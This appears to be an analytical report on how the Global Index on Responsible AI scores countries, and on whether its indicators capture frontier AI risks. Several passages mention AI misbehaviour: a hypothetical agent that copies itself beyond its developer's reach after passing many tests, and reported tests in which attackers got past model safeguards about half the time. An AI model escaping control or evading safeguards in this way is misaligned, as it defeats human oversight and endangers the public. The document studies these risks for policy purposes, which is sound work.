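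The definition also leaves unclear whether law made above the national level counts. EU regulations bind companies in every member state, but they are neither national nor federal in the ordinary sense. Kumar and colleagues attribute the high data protection scores of developed countries partly to the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, so researchers probably counted EU law, or at least the national laws that accompany it. The same question arises for the EU's AI Act, which imposes special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

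The Center has not announced a change to the national-or-federal rule for the second edition. Its press release refers to countries' "national frameworks" and counts how many have "a national AI policy", which fits the old rule but does not confirm that it still applies. Until the Center says otherwise, it is safer to assume that state and city laws still receive no points.

### The evidence windows

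The first edition's evidence window ran from 1 November 2021 to 1 November 2023, and the second edition's from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025. The opening dates seem to matter less than the closing dates. Adams and colleagues highlight Brazil's national AI strategy, which dates from April 2021, so a framework already in place when the window opened could apparently count.

The first evidence window closed on the day the first international AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in England. Most of the national institutes that test advanced models were set up after the summit, so the first edition could not have given governments credit for them, whatever its indicators measured. The second window is much more likely to include them.

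Results were published about seven months after the first window closed and about nine months after the second. Some delay is unavoidable when so many people have to collect and review evidence. But it can make a government's record look better than it is, because a measure repealed after the closing date still counts until the next edition.

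## How evidence becomes a country score

After the reviews, GIRAI's staff turned each country's approved answers into numbers. In the first edition, every country received a score from 0 to 100 for each thematic area in each pillar, 57 scores in all, and the team combined these into one. Their method of combining scores limits how much any one subject can contribute, and this would apply to frontier safety even if it had its own thematic area.

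### The formula

Adams and colleagues describe the steps in words. The team averaged a country's 19 area scores within each pillar, multiplied each average by a coefficient, and added up the three results using weights. As a formula:

Pillar score = c × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₉) ÷ 19

Index score = 0.4 × F + 0.4 × A + 0.2 × N

Here s₁ to s₁₉ are the country's area scores in one pillar, and c is its coefficient for that pillar. F, A and N are the resulting pillar scores for government frameworks, government actions and non-state actors.

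Kumar and colleagues give the pillar weights as 40% for frameworks, 40% for actions and 20% for non-state actors. The 2024 index report says only that each pillar has "a specific weight" and refers readers to the project's website for the full method. IDFI gives Georgia's pillar scores as 28.30 for frameworks, 7.93 for actions and 16.69 for non-state actors. Applying the weights to these scores gives 17.83, the total Georgia received. Other weights could produce the same total, but such round weights are unlikely to match it to two decimal places by coincidence. The match also means that the published pillar scores already include the coefficients.

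Kumar and colleagues apply the coefficient before averaging the areas, while Adams and colleagues apply it afterwards. The order makes no difference if every area in a pillar has the same coefficient.

The area scores depend on rules, fixed in advance, for converting answers into points. Kumar and colleagues do not give these rules, so it is hard to tell how many more points a binding law earns than a voluntary guideline. They say the team put each indicator on the 0 to 100 scale with a minimum-maximum formula, which subtracts the lowest value from a country's value, divides by the gap between the lowest and highest values, and multiplies by 100. It is unclear whether the highest value is the most the questionnaire allows or the most any country achieved. If it is the latter, a country with a weak rule on a subject few countries regulate could score 100 on that indicator because no other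 country had a stronger rule.

The scores for the three dimensions follow a different procedure. Georgia scored 17.20 on Human Rights and AI, 11.03 on Responsible AI Governance and 20.60 on Responsible AI Capacities. If the overall score were an average of these, weighted by the number of areas in each dimension, it would be just under 15. The dimension scores therefore don't show how much one area added to a country's total. Working that out requires the underlying data, which the project has published.

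### The coefficients

Adams and colleagues built the coefficients from six existing data series. Four come from the World Bank: Rule of Law, Regulatory Quality, Government Effectiveness and Control of Corruption. The other two come from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on political rights and civil liberties: Freedom of Expression and Belief, and Associational and Organizational Rights.

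The 2024 index report says that the coefficients reflect how effective government frameworks and actions are and how freely non-state actors can operate. The World Bank series therefore almost certainly adjust the two government pillars, and the Freedom House series the non-state pillar. The report does not say which of the four World Bank series apply to frameworks and which to actions, but Rule of Law and Regulatory Quality would suit frameworks, and the other two would suit actions.

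The report also doesn't explain how the team combined the series into a coefficient, so the formula can only show the coefficient as c. Its lower limit is 0.25, according to Kumar and colleagues, and its upper limit is presumably 1, since they describe it in terms of how much of its score a country keeps.

The four World Bank series measure what people think of a government in general, and none is specifically about AI. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025), which explains the current version, describes them as composites of perception data from 35 sources, including household and firm surveys and expert assessments. Government Effectiveness, for example, covers the perceived quality of the civil service and the credibility of a government's decisions.

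Adams and colleagues did not assess the quality of the laws and policies they counted, so they used these series and the data on government actions as a substitute. This makes some sense for frontier safety, because a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities does little where companies can ignore the courts. But the substitute is crude. A government with a respected civil service keeps nearly all its points for a testing law even if the responsible agency has no staff who can run the tests. The coefficient also multiplies strong and weak laws in the same country by the same number, so it cannot distinguish between them.

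Regulatory Quality is an especially odd fit. The World Bank defines it as a government's perceived ability to make policies and regulations "that promote private sector development". Giving a regulator the power to halt a model's release would not obviously improve a country's rating, and could lower it slightly if firms saw the power as a burden.

### A hypothetical country

Suppose a country averages 60 on government frameworks, 50 on government actions and 70 on non-state actors, with coefficients of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.

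| Pillar | Average of 19 areas | Coefficient | Pillar score | Weight | Points in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government frameworks | 60 | 0.9 | 54 | 0.4 | 21.6 |
| Government actions | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.4 | 16.0 |
| Non-state actors | 70 | 1.0 | 70 | 0.2 | 14.0 |
| Total | | | | | 51.6 |

On the same evidence, the country would score 58 without the coefficients and 14.5 with the lowest possible coefficient in every pillar.

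Now suppose the country passes a law requiring developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and the law raises the country's framework score for Safety, Accuracy and Reliability from 40 to 100. Spread over 19 areas, the 60-point gain raises the framework average by about 3.2. The coefficient reduces this to 2.8 and the pillar's weight to 1.1, so the country's score rises from 51.6 to 52.7.

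A single area can add at most 100/19, or about 5.3 points, to a country's index score. A country gains this much if its score in that area goes from 0 to 100 in all three pillars and its coefficients are all 1. Frameworks and actions would each contribute 2.1 points, and non-state actors 1.1. With coefficients of 0.25, the same improvement would add only 1.3 points.

A law that counts in six areas, as the Georgian banking order does, can add more than this. Raising a country's framework scores from 0 to 100 in all six would add as much as 12.6 points.

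In other indexes, the weight of a single item depends on the index's structure. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) reviews nine of them. The AI and Democratic Values Index asks 12 questions, each worth a twelfth of the maximum score. Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index averages equally at every level, which gives individual indicators very unequal weights. Having a national AI strategy is the only indicator in its dimension and counts for about 8% of the total, while cybersecurity shares a dimension with four other indicators and counts for less than 2%. In an index that averages by dimension, the weight of a frontier safety indicator would therefore depend on how many other indicators shared its dimension.

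### Adding a twentieth area

Suppose the first edition had included a twentieth thematic area for frontier safety. A country that averages 80 across the existing 19 areas, before any coefficients, has a total of 19 × 80 = 1,520. If it scored 0 on frontier safety, its average would fall to 1,520/20 = 76. If it scored 100, with full marks in all three pillars, its average would rise to 1,620/20 = 81.

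The country therefore loses four points for doing nothing but gains only one for doing everything. A new area raises a country's average only if the country does better there than it does elsewhere. A country that averages 20 would fall to 19 if it did nothing and rise to 24 if it did everything. In both cases, the difference between doing nothing and doing everything is five points.

In the second edition, about five points separate first place from fifth, so the five points available for frontier safety can affect a country's rank. But a government could ignore frontier safety and still do very well, because a country with full marks in the other 19 areas would score 95.

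An ordinary average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, lowers the total more when one score is very low. A country with 80 in 19 areas and 1 in the twentieth would have a geometric mean of about 64. That seems too harsh for GIRAI, since most countries have no frontier developer and would lose many points for lacking rules they may not need.

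### An area where nearly every country scores zero

Index designers have good reason to avoid indicators on which almost every country scores zero, because they barely separate most countries. If every country scored zero in the twentieth area, all their unadjusted averages would fall by 5% and the ranking before coefficients are applied would stay the same.

The problem remains when a few countries have the measure. Suppose that two of the 135 countries in the second edition required dangerous-capability testing and the other 133 did not. The indicator would distinguish between the two countries in only 266 of the 9,045 possible pairs, or about 3%. An indicator that half the countries met would do so in about 50%.

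GIRAI already includes some measures that few countries have adopted. Adams and colleagues found government frameworks on public procurement of AI in only 24 countries, and frameworks on gender equality also in 24. In the second edition, the Global Center on AI Governance found that only 18% of countries require disclosure of the AI systems government uses. But even on that indicator, the two countries differ in nearly 30% of possible pairs, so these examples only partly answer the objection.

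A measure that few countries have adopted can become common, and an index that leaves it out won't record the change. By the second edition, the number of countries with frameworks on gender and AI had risen from 24 to 55. If the team had dropped gender equality in 2024 because so few countries had acted on it, they would have had no baseline for measuring that growth.

The team could also apply the frontier area only to states that host frontier developers. If the two countries with testing rules were among four hosts, the indicator would distinguish four of the six possible pairs of hosts (67%), which is far more useful than distinguishing 3% of pairs. Countries such as Georgia would also no longer lose points for not regulating frontier developers when they host none.

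However, this would make countries' scores harder to compare. A host country that averaged 80 could fall to 76 because it had no frontier measures, and rank below a country that averaged 78 and was never assessed on them. One can argue that hosting a dangerous industry brings extra duties, but the two countries would still be scored on different criteria. The team would also have to decide which countries count as hosts, and revise the list whenever a new company caught up with the leaders or an existing one fell behind.

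Reporting frontier safety separately would avoid most of these difficulties. The main score would stay as it is, and a short additional table would show which host countries require testing, incident reporting or independent audits. One precedent is the European Commission's AI Watch Index, which, according to Puerta Pereira, presents 22 indicators without combining them into a ranking. Governments may care less about a result that doesn't affect their rank, but a separate table still seems the best option because readers could see what each country had done, which they couldn't learn from a five-point change in an overall score.

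### How the scores are distributed

Most countries did badly in the first edition. Adams and colleagues report that 67% scored 25 or below and 25% scored above 25 and up to 50. Only 8%, or about a dozen countries, scored above 50. Georgia ranked 60th out of 138 with fewer than 18 points, so more than half of the countries scored below 18. Small differences in the evidence could have moved many of them up or down the table.

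A country can score low even if its government has paid attention to AI. Of the 34 countries that scored between 25 and 50, 79% had a national AI strategy. A strategy may raise a country's score in some areas, but it adds little to the average if it doesn't address most of the 19 areas. Adams and colleagues also point out that AI governance is unlikely to be a priority where few people use AI.

For the second edition, the Global Center on AI Governance reports an average score of about 35 out of 100. The average was 55 in the global North and 27 in the global South, and Africa had the lowest regional average at 22. These figures measure general performance on the index's subjects, so the global North's 55 is not evidence that governments there are halfway to adequate oversight of frontier models.

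### Development and scores

Richer countries seem to score higher, but the evidence is less precise than it looks. Kumar and colleagues, writing in the UN telecommunications agency's ITU Journal, found the large gap described earlier between developed, developing and underdeveloped countries. But they compared group averages without testing how closely scores follow national income, and they did not define the groups. The developed group, which averages 64.16, must be quite narrow, because the same study reports averages of only 38.94 for Europe and 48.66 for North America.

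Some of the study's other figures may be unreliable. It gives the same averages, 79.56 for international cooperation and 74.79 for data protection, for Europe in one place and for all developed countries in another. Kumar and colleagues also filled in some missing values with zeros or regional averages, which they acknowledge could introduce bias.

The coefficients can't account for all of the gap between rich and poor countries. Even if every underdeveloped country had the lowest possible coefficient, 0.25, and every developed country had a coefficient of 1, removing the adjustment would raise the underdeveloped average only from 2.86 to 11.44, less than a fifth of the developed average. Most of the gap must therefore come from the evidence that researchers found or failed to find.

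Wealth does not guarantee a high score. Kumar and colleagues cite Saudi Arabia, which scored 28.95, as a case where large investments did not produce effective governance. The gap between developed and underdeveloped countries varies by subject. In international cooperation, where countries could earn credit for adopting the UNESCO Recommendation, underdeveloped countries averaged 17.56. They averaged zero in Responsibility and Accountability, where developed countries averaged 59.42. Joining an international agreement costs a poor government much less than building institutions that can hold companies responsible for harm, and a body that tests frontier models would cost even more.

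Kumar and colleagues also argue that countries and regions with strong AI governance use it to build leading language models. They point to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in North America and Mistral in France. This is a weak argument for cause and effect, because wealthy regions have more money for both regulators and AI companies. They also mention DeepSeek-R1, a competitive model from China, whose approach to governance they treat as an exception.

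They also found a correlation of 0.94 between countries' scores for data protection and for transparency, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two areas that correlate this closely add little separate information about how countries differ. Part of the correlation probably comes from the method, since both areas use the same coefficients and one document can count in both. A frontier area would probably correlate less closely with the rest, because so few governments have acted on the subject. It could therefore add new information about the host countries, though it would distinguish few of the others from one another.

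### Comparing the two editions

The second edition was meant to allow comparison over time. AI4D describes the project as tracking the gaps that the first edition found, and the Global Center on AI Governance's *Open Call* (2025), an invitation to web developers, promised "time-series comparisons". But the *Open Call* also promised new thematic dimensions, and changing what an index measures makes its scores harder to compare over time.

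The overall scores of the two editions are not safely comparable. Africa's average was 5.83 in the first edition, according to Kumar and colleagues, and 22 in the second. African governments adopted more AI policies in between, but it is hard to believe that their achievements nearly quadrupled in two years. The top score fell from 86.16 in the first edition (the Netherlands) to 74.66 in the second, even though the average number of topics covered by national frameworks in the global North rose from 8.2 to 11.1.

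The new design is the most likely explanation, although the Center's press release does not give the weights of the new pillars. If the Enabling Conditions pillar gives countries points for their general political and legal environment, for example, a country with almost no AI policy could score well above zero, which would raise the lowest scores. Because the design changed, the 5.3-point limit applies only to the first edition.

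The number of countries with a particular type of framework is a better guide to change, provided the definition stayed roughly the same. The Center mostly compares the editions this way. It reports that the average number of topics covered in the global South rose from 2.5 to 4.7, and that the region accounted for 203 of the 306 new cases of a country covering an indicator. The share of countries with a national AI strategy or similar policy rose from 39% to 54%. The number with labour protection frameworks changed much less, from 33 in the first edition to 39 in the second.

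## What the index counts as AI safety

Safety, Accuracy and Reliability is the only one of the 19 thematic areas in GIRAI's first edition with safety in its title. It is the most obvious place for a rule on frontier models to earn credit. Adams and Stone, who defined the area, placed it under the heading Technical Standards.

The Global Index on Responsible AI defines safety in the everyday sense as protection from danger, risk or injury. For AI, it focuses on technical solutions that make systems work safely and reliably, without causing new harms or adding to existing risks. Accuracy means that a system's results contain no errors, and it requires promptly correcting or removing wrong data. Reliability is the probability that a system will do its job correctly over a set period, with consistent and reproducible results.

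The area's stated purpose is to assess what countries have done to make AI safer through accuracy and reliability. That is narrower than the phrase about new harms, which could cover almost any danger, including a model that helps somebody make a weapon.

Accuracy and reliability do little to prevent catastrophic misuse. A model that gives correct instructions for making a pathogen whenever someone asks is accurate and reliable, and it is more dangerous than a model that makes mistakes. Correcting errors in the training data would not help, because a model can learn how to make a pathogen from sound scientific papers.

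The definition fits loss of control somewhat better. An AI agent that copied itself to computers outside its developer's reach would not be doing its job correctly, so one could call it unreliable. However, a probability of correct performance is most useful for failures that happen often enough to measure. An agent might behave well in thousands of tests and escape once, and its developer could have done little to predict the escape from those tests.

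### Foreseeable misuse

Adams and Stone base the area on Principle 1.4 of the OECD AI Principles. Under this principle, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle, and the organisations responsible for them should assess risks continually. They should also keep track of the data, processes and decisions behind a system so that people can trace what happened.

Adams and Stone add, in words close to the OECD's, that AI systems should not pose disproportionate risks under normal use, foreseeable use or misuse. This part of the definition comes closest to covering catastrophic misuse, which governments can reasonably be expected to foresee.

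But misuse appears only in the background to the definition. The descriptions of what counts in each pillar mention safety, accuracy and reliability, but not misuse. A researcher who found a rule against misuse could have cited the background to justify including it, but the pillar descriptions gave researchers no particular reason to look for one.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, treats reliability, safety and security as separate subjects. Its definition of safety includes risks to people's wellbeing, political systems and human rights, and its definition of security includes protection against misuse. The report also cites research in which making a model safer made it less accurate, a trade-off that a single score for both would hide. For example, a model that refuses more questions about dangerous chemistry will probably also refuse some harmless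 ones.

### Three examples from Japan

Adams and Stone illustrate each pillar with an example from Japan. For government frameworks, they chose guidelines on assessing the reliability of AI in industrial plant safety. Japan's economy ministry published the second edition in March 2021 with the health and labour ministry and the disaster management agency. The guidelines help plant owners get accurate results from AI and give suppliers a way to assess their products' reliability.

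This is useful work, since a company that uses AI to look for corroded pipes needs to know how often it misses one. A mistake could also kill many people if it led to an explosion at a chemical plant. But this is the danger of a system failing, which differs from the danger a frontier model can pose by working well.

The example of a government action is Japan's work on international standards. The national research institute AIST and the Japanese Standards Association develop industrial standards for AI with the economy ministry's support. They also take part in SC 42, the AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Adams and Stone mention that Tokyo hosted meetings of SC 42 and a 2022 conference of the Global Partnership on AI, so hosting a conference could apparently help a country earn credit.

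SC 42 produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Stanford HAI reports that 36% of surveyed organisations named it as an influence on their responsible AI practices in 2025. A committee like this could also agree on how to test for dangerous capabilities, but Adams and Stone single out SC 42's work on the accuracy and reliability of models and their results.

The Global Index on Responsible AI uses Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, as its example of a non-state actor. Fujitsu set up an external advisory committee on AI ethics and, in 2022, opened an office for AI ethics and governance. Its commitments include using its experience to make AI more reliable. If an office and a stated commitment are enough to count, a frontier developer's safety team would easily qualify, and so would an ethics office with no power to delay a release.

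The bar for governments was also low. Adams and Stone accepted draft policies as frameworks and counted both working groups and bodies that check compliance as government actions.

### What the researchers found

Most governments had not done even this much by November 2023. Adams and colleagues report that 36% of the 138 countries had a government framework or action on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI systems. They found frameworks in 34 countries (25%) and actions in 38 (28%).

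They do not explain what the 38 countries' "steps" were. The 38 cannot include every country with government activity, because 36% of 138 is about 50. If the 38 are the countries with government actions, which seems likely, then about 22 countries had both actions and frameworks (38 + 34 − 50), about 16 had only actions, 12 had only frameworks and 88 had neither.

The frameworks may also be weaker than the description suggests. Adams and colleagues write that the 34 countries have frameworks "to enforce technical safety and security standards", but the definition includes guidelines that nobody can enforce. They do not say how many of the 34 countries' frameworks were binding, although they give that figure for labour protection.

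Both cases that Adams and colleagues praise are non-binding. In 2022, the United Arab Emirates adopted AI ethics principles and guidelines that encourage organisations to keep their data accurate, document how they test and verify their systems, and carry out vulnerability assessments, which check how a system behaves in unexpected circumstances. In 2023, the government published a further guideline on using AI in public services.

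The vulnerability assessments come closest to frontier safety. A developer could use one to test whether a user can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. But unexpected circumstances also include a broken sensor or an unusual benefits claim, and organisations don't have to follow the guidelines.

Ireland's *AI Standards & Assurance Roadmap* (June 2023) is a plan for standards and for checking that companies meet them. It calls for timely guidance to industry on how AI regulation will work and recommends that checks on high-risk AI systems fit in with existing safety certification. "High-risk" is an EU legal term for uses such as hiring and medical devices. Even a simple program can be high-risk in this sense, so a high-risk system is not necessarily one of the most capable.

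Adams and colleagues call the low numbers "deeply concerning", partly because cases of malicious AI use are increasing. But they do not report how many countries had measures against malicious use, and neither of their two examples is mainly about it. A country could score well in this area without doing anything about malicious use.

They also conclude that there are "major gaps in ensuring the safety, security and reliability of AI systems", which fairly describes what governments had done. But they also claim that the technical integrity of AI around the world is at risk. The evidence cannot show this, because the first edition does not assess AI systems.

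Kumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between responsibility and "technical robustness" in the same data. No thematic area is called "technical robustness", but they probably mean Safety, Accuracy and Reliability. They suggest that clear accountability makes AI more secure, but overlapping documents and shared coefficients could explain much of this correlation too.

### Frontier measures under the 2024 definition

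Each kind of frontier measure has some connection to the area, but the definition never mentions the feature that makes it a frontier measure.

| Frontier measure | What could count | What the definition leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Requirements that a system must meet before use | A level of dangerous ability at which stricter duties begin |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Rules on testing and managing risk | Tests of how much harm a user could do with a working model |
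| Security of model weights | Rules on secure AI systems | Protection against theft of the model itself |
| Serious-incident reporting | Records that let somebody trace a failure | A duty to tell a public authority within a set time |
| Published safety frameworks | A company's public commitment to reliable AI | The severe risks a developer tests for, and what it will do about them |
| Independent audit | A public body that checks compliance | Checks on a developer's own claims about severe risks |
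| Power to halt a deployment | The same public body, if it has that power | Any minimum power for the body |

The index's researchers would probably have accepted most of these measures as evidence. A law that requires developers to test frontier models is plainly about AI safety, and they accepted documents much less closely related to it. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the US government, fell just inside the evidence window and would have been hard to exclude from an area with "safety" in its title.

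But such an order counts in the same area as advice on keeping data up to date. Guidance on the accuracy of government chatbots matches the area's stated purpose exactly, while a duty to test whether AI systems could help with biological weapons matches only the general language about harm and misuse. A binding law might earn more points than guidance, but only because of its legal force, not because of the danger it addresses.

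The 2024 report's recommendations have the same emphasis. Adams and colleagues twice advise governments to adopt technical standards for AI safety, but none of their recommendations concerns dangerous capabilities or control over advanced AI. These priorities were reasonable for the many low-scoring countries, most of which had few AI rules of any kind, but they offered little to the few governments with a frontier developer to regulate.

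### The promise to assess frontier technologies

Adams and colleagues promised to cover frontier technologies in the second edition and gave one example, generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content. Generative AI includes today's frontier models, but also small image generators and ordinary chatbots. Even if the team had fully kept its promise, the added coverage might therefore have had little to do with severe risks.

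The second edition does not appear to have a separate indicator for frontier technologies, and none of its five dimensions is dedicated to new or advanced technology. The Global Center on AI Governance announced ten main findings, none of which is about how governments respond to generative AI. The announcement mentions generative AI only to report that 53% of the world's population has used it.

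The Center probably came closest by including harms that generative AI makes worse. Frameworks on AI-facilitated misinformation, for example, would cover fake videos of politicians. This approach is arguably better than a separate indicator because it focuses on what the technology does to people, but it leaves out harms that require a highly capable model, such as expert help with a weapon.

The introduction to the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), another country index, explicitly lists malicious exploitation and existential risks alongside privacy breaches and unintended consequences. Naming a risk is easier than measuring what governments do about it, but it gives readers a reason to look for a matching indicator and to complain if there isn't one.

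### Trust and Safety in 2026

The second edition has a dimension called Trust and Safety. The Center's announcement does not list the dimension's indicators, but one of the ten findings covers three subjects that clearly fit: AI safety and security, government misuse of AI, and AI-facilitated misinformation and violence. The dimension may include others, such as data protection.

The Center calls AI safety and security one of the fastest-growing areas of AI governance and says much of the activity concerns technical safeguards. It does not announce how many countries have frameworks, so readers cannot compare the result with the 34 countries of the first edition.

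Adding security to the title could help frontier measures. In describing its African safety hub, the Global Center on AI Governance says that safety includes technical ways of making systems work safely and reliably, which is close to the 2024 definition, and that security means protecting systems against malicious threats. If the index uses the same meanings, a rule that developers must protect model weights from theft would fit much better than before. A rule against helping users make weapons would still fit poorly, because it addresses misuse of the system rather than attacks on it.

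The Center found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries, 26% of those in the second edition. The Center also refers to documented cases of "unacceptable-risk AI" in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. The phrase resembles the EU AI Act's category of prohibited practices, which includes social scoring and some uses of facial recognition.

This is a welcome addition because it records what governments do with AI as well as what they promise in their policies. However, evidence of misuse is easier to find where journalists and campaigners can work freely, and a government that jails its critics may leave few public traces of its surveillance. The 35 countries are only those where researchers found evidence, so the true number is probably higher.

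**Misinformation and violence.** Of 135 countries, 49 (36%) have frameworks on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence. By "violence," the Center probably means abuse such as threats and fake sexual images, because researchers on gender and technology commonly use the phrase this way and the Center studies gendered AI harms at its African hub. The word could also cover an attack with a weapon that AI helped design.

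According to Premium Times' *Nigeria ranks first in Africa, 38th globally in responsible AI index*, Nigeria's best score was 63.45, on Trust and Safety. It scored 52.06 on Inclusion and Diversity, 49.63 on Ethics and Sustainability, 40.85 on Labour and Skills, and 23.65 on AI Use in Public Service Delivery. The average of these five scores is 45.93, exactly the overall score the Center published. The five dimensions therefore almost certainly have equal weight, which would mean Trust and Safety can add up to 20 points to a country's total.

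Premium Times appears to get some other details wrong. It ranks South Africa second in Africa with 29.68 points, while the Center ranks Egypt second with 41.26. But the five Nigerian scores are probably right, since an error in them would be unlikely to leave their average correct to two decimal places.

The newspaper also gives Nigeria's scores for the new pillars: 51.18 for AI Policy, 26.94 for Civil Society Engagement and 41.76 for Enabling Conditions. With weights of 60%, 10% and 30%, these also give 45.93. This is weaker evidence, because one country's total can fit more than one set of weights. If those are the weights and they apply within each dimension, up to 40% of a Trust and Safety score could come from something other than government policy on AI.

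A frontier measure would therefore affect only part of the 20 points. For example, if the dimension had four equally weighted indicators, each would be worth at most five points, and the safety and security indicator would cover a testing law along with every other rule on the subject.

Nigeria has no frontier developer, so its score of 63.45 is unlikely to reflect strict rules for frontier models. The Nigerian policies that the index report praises are about AI literacy and children's personal data. A country can evidently score high on Trust and Safety with ordinary AI policy.

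### Whether AI safety is too technical

The Center's main conclusion about this dimension is that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and do too little about human harms. Many people who work on AI and human rights would agree. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, published by the Global Network Initiative, a group that works on free expression and privacy, describes a meeting where many participants, especially from the global South, saw safety mainly as a matter of harms already happening. They mentioned biased and discriminatory systems, misinformation and declining trust in institutions. Some worried that overemphasizing frontier risks could lead people to overlook these harms.

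The Center's figures support half of the conclusion. Only 36% of countries have frameworks on misinformation and violence, and only 41% have them on children's rights. But the announcement gives no figure for technical safety, so it does not show that governments favour it. Nor did the first edition show this preference, since 34 countries had frameworks in the safety area, compared with 35 for access to remedy and 43 for impact assessments.

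The first edition, published in 2024, may also have encouraged the approach that the Center criticised in 2026. Adams and Stone defined AI safety in terms of technical solutions, and Adams and colleagues recommended technical standards. But the 2024 report also urged governments to protect women, children and workers, so a government that adopted only the standards would have followed only part of the advice.

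There is good evidence that the technical safeguards on frontier models are too weak. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarised tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past a model's safeguards about half of the time, even though defences had improved during the year.

These results also show why reliability is a poor measure of protection against misuse. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts would mean that each attempt had about a 6.7% chance. The safeguard would then work more than 93% of the time, but an attacker who made 50 attempts would still have about a 97% chance of getting through. This is only a rough illustration, because real attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent.

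Stanford HAI reports a similar weakness. Several frontier models earned good safety ratings under normal use on the AILuminate benchmark, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to break its safeguards. Developers have also become less open, which makes it harder for a government to check whether safeguards work. Their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

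A developer's safeguards also matter less once others can download a comparable model. The *International AI Safety Report* update found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Users can modify these models to remove their safeguards. This gives some support to the Center's view that technical measures are not enough. However, the missing measures in this case would include defences against cyberattacks and tighter control of dangerous biological materials, as well as protections for human rights.

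Grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) suggest that, at least for companies, attention to severe risks does not come at the expense of present harms. The institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and its review panel graded nine developers. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- to F, as did grades for current harms.

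Anthropic had the best grade for both safety frameworks and current harms, and Mistral failed both, which suggests that work on severe risks doesn't lead companies to neglect present harms. But the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better on current harms than on frameworks, and Meta did the reverse. Nine companies are also a small sample, and governments may face harder choices, especially where one small office handles all AI policy.

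The Center's complaint and the worry about frontier safeguards can both be valid, because "technical" covers very different rules. Japan's guidelines for industrial plants and a test of whether an AI model will help with biological weapons are both technical, but a government could have many rules of the first kind and none of the second. Technical safeguards can also protect individual people, as when a chatbot refuses to make fake sexual images of a classmate. The tricks that defeat this safeguard can also work on safeguards against helping with weapons.

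In its annual report, the Center promised to release all the evidence from the second edition as open data. Someone could then sort the safety and security frameworks by whether they are meant to address the performance of ordinary systems, harms to particular groups, or severe risks from frontier models. That would test the Center's claim directly and produce the count of frontier measures that neither edition has published.

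## Whether the other indicators reach loss of control or catastrophic misuse

A country can earn credit under Safety, Accuracy and Reliability for a rule on frontier models or for a guideline on keeping data accurate. One of the 18 other thematic areas in GIRAI's first edition might deal with severe risks more directly. A frontier measure might also earn points under headings that don't mention safety, since a single document can count in several areas.

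The same test can sort all 18 areas into three groups. The first group contains areas that mention loss of control, catastrophic misuse or frontier models. The second contains areas that don't mention them, but where a frontier measure could earn credit because it fits the subject. The third contains areas where even a very strict law on frontier models would fall outside the subject. A frontier law might include a chapter on children's data and earn credit under Children's Rights, but that doesn't count here because the credit would be for the chapter on children.

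The 2024 report by Adams and colleagues lists the thematic areas but not the definitions that researchers used. The verdicts below are therefore based on the titles and, where possible, on the report's comments and examples or on the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Five are based on the title alone. Four of the Recommendation's principles share their titles with thematic areas, and it also has a policy area on ethical impact assessment. An official definition could overturn any of the 18 verdicts, because a definition can be narrower than its title, as it was for safety.

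| Thematic area | Verdict | Reason | Basis beyond the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Oversight and Determination | Could credit | A duty to keep a model stoppable is a form of oversight | UNESCO text, 2024 report |
| Proportionality and Do No Harm | Could credit | "Harm" has no upper limit | UNESCO text |
| Impact Assessments | Could credit | Tests for dangerous capabilities assess potential harm | UNESCO text, 2024 report |
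| Responsibility and Accountability | Could credit | Audits and incident reports make developers answerable | UNESCO text |
| Transparency and Explainability | Could credit | A law can make developers publish safety frameworks | UNESCO text |
| National AI Policy | Could credit | A strategy can include plans for severe risks | 2024 report |
| International Cooperation | Could credit | Governments can make agreements about frontier models | 2024 report |
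| Public Procurement | Could credit | Ministries could buy only models that passed certain tests | 2024 report |
| Access to Remedy and Redress | No place | Helps people after harm, which no frontier measure does | 2024 report |
| Bias and Unfair Discrimination | No place | Concerns unequal treatment | 2024 report |
| Children's Rights | No place | Concerns the protection of one group | None |
| Competition Authorities | No place | Concerns market power | None |
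| Cultural and Linguistic Diversity | No place | Concerns languages and heritage | 2024 report |
| Data Protection and Privacy | No place | Concerns personal data, which model weights ordinarily are not | None |
| Gender Equality | No place | Concerns equality between women and men | 2024 report |
| Labour Protection and Right to Work | No place | Concerns workers whom AI affects | 2024 report |
| Public Participation and Awareness | No place | A consultation is not itself a frontier measure | None |
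| Public Sector Skills Development | No place | Training officials creates neither a rule nor a public body | None |

As far as the titles, the report and the UNESCO text show, none of the 18 areas explicitly covers loss of control or catastrophic misuse. A frontier safety measure could count towards eight of the areas, but not the other ten.

The definitions that exist suggest that researchers would have accepted a broad range of evidence. For the safety area, Adams and Stone list private military organisations, media outlets, organised ethnic groups and trade unions among the possible non-state actors. *Responsible AI R&D Thematic Area Narrative* (Adams and Stone, 2025) gives nearly the same list for the research area that the team later dropped. Adams and Stone probably wrote the lists of acceptable evidence from a template and tailored them little to each subject. A law on frontier AI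 would easily have qualified under such lists, but they would not have prompted researchers to look for one.

Public Procurement is the least relevant of the eight areas to loss of control and catastrophic misuse. In its standard documents for public contracts, Chile asks suppliers of AI systems for fairness metrics, data protection measures and bias analyses. A government could add tests for dangerous capabilities to such a list, but the requirement would bind only companies that want to sell to the state, and they could still release an untested model to everyone else.

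### Human oversight and the power to stop a system

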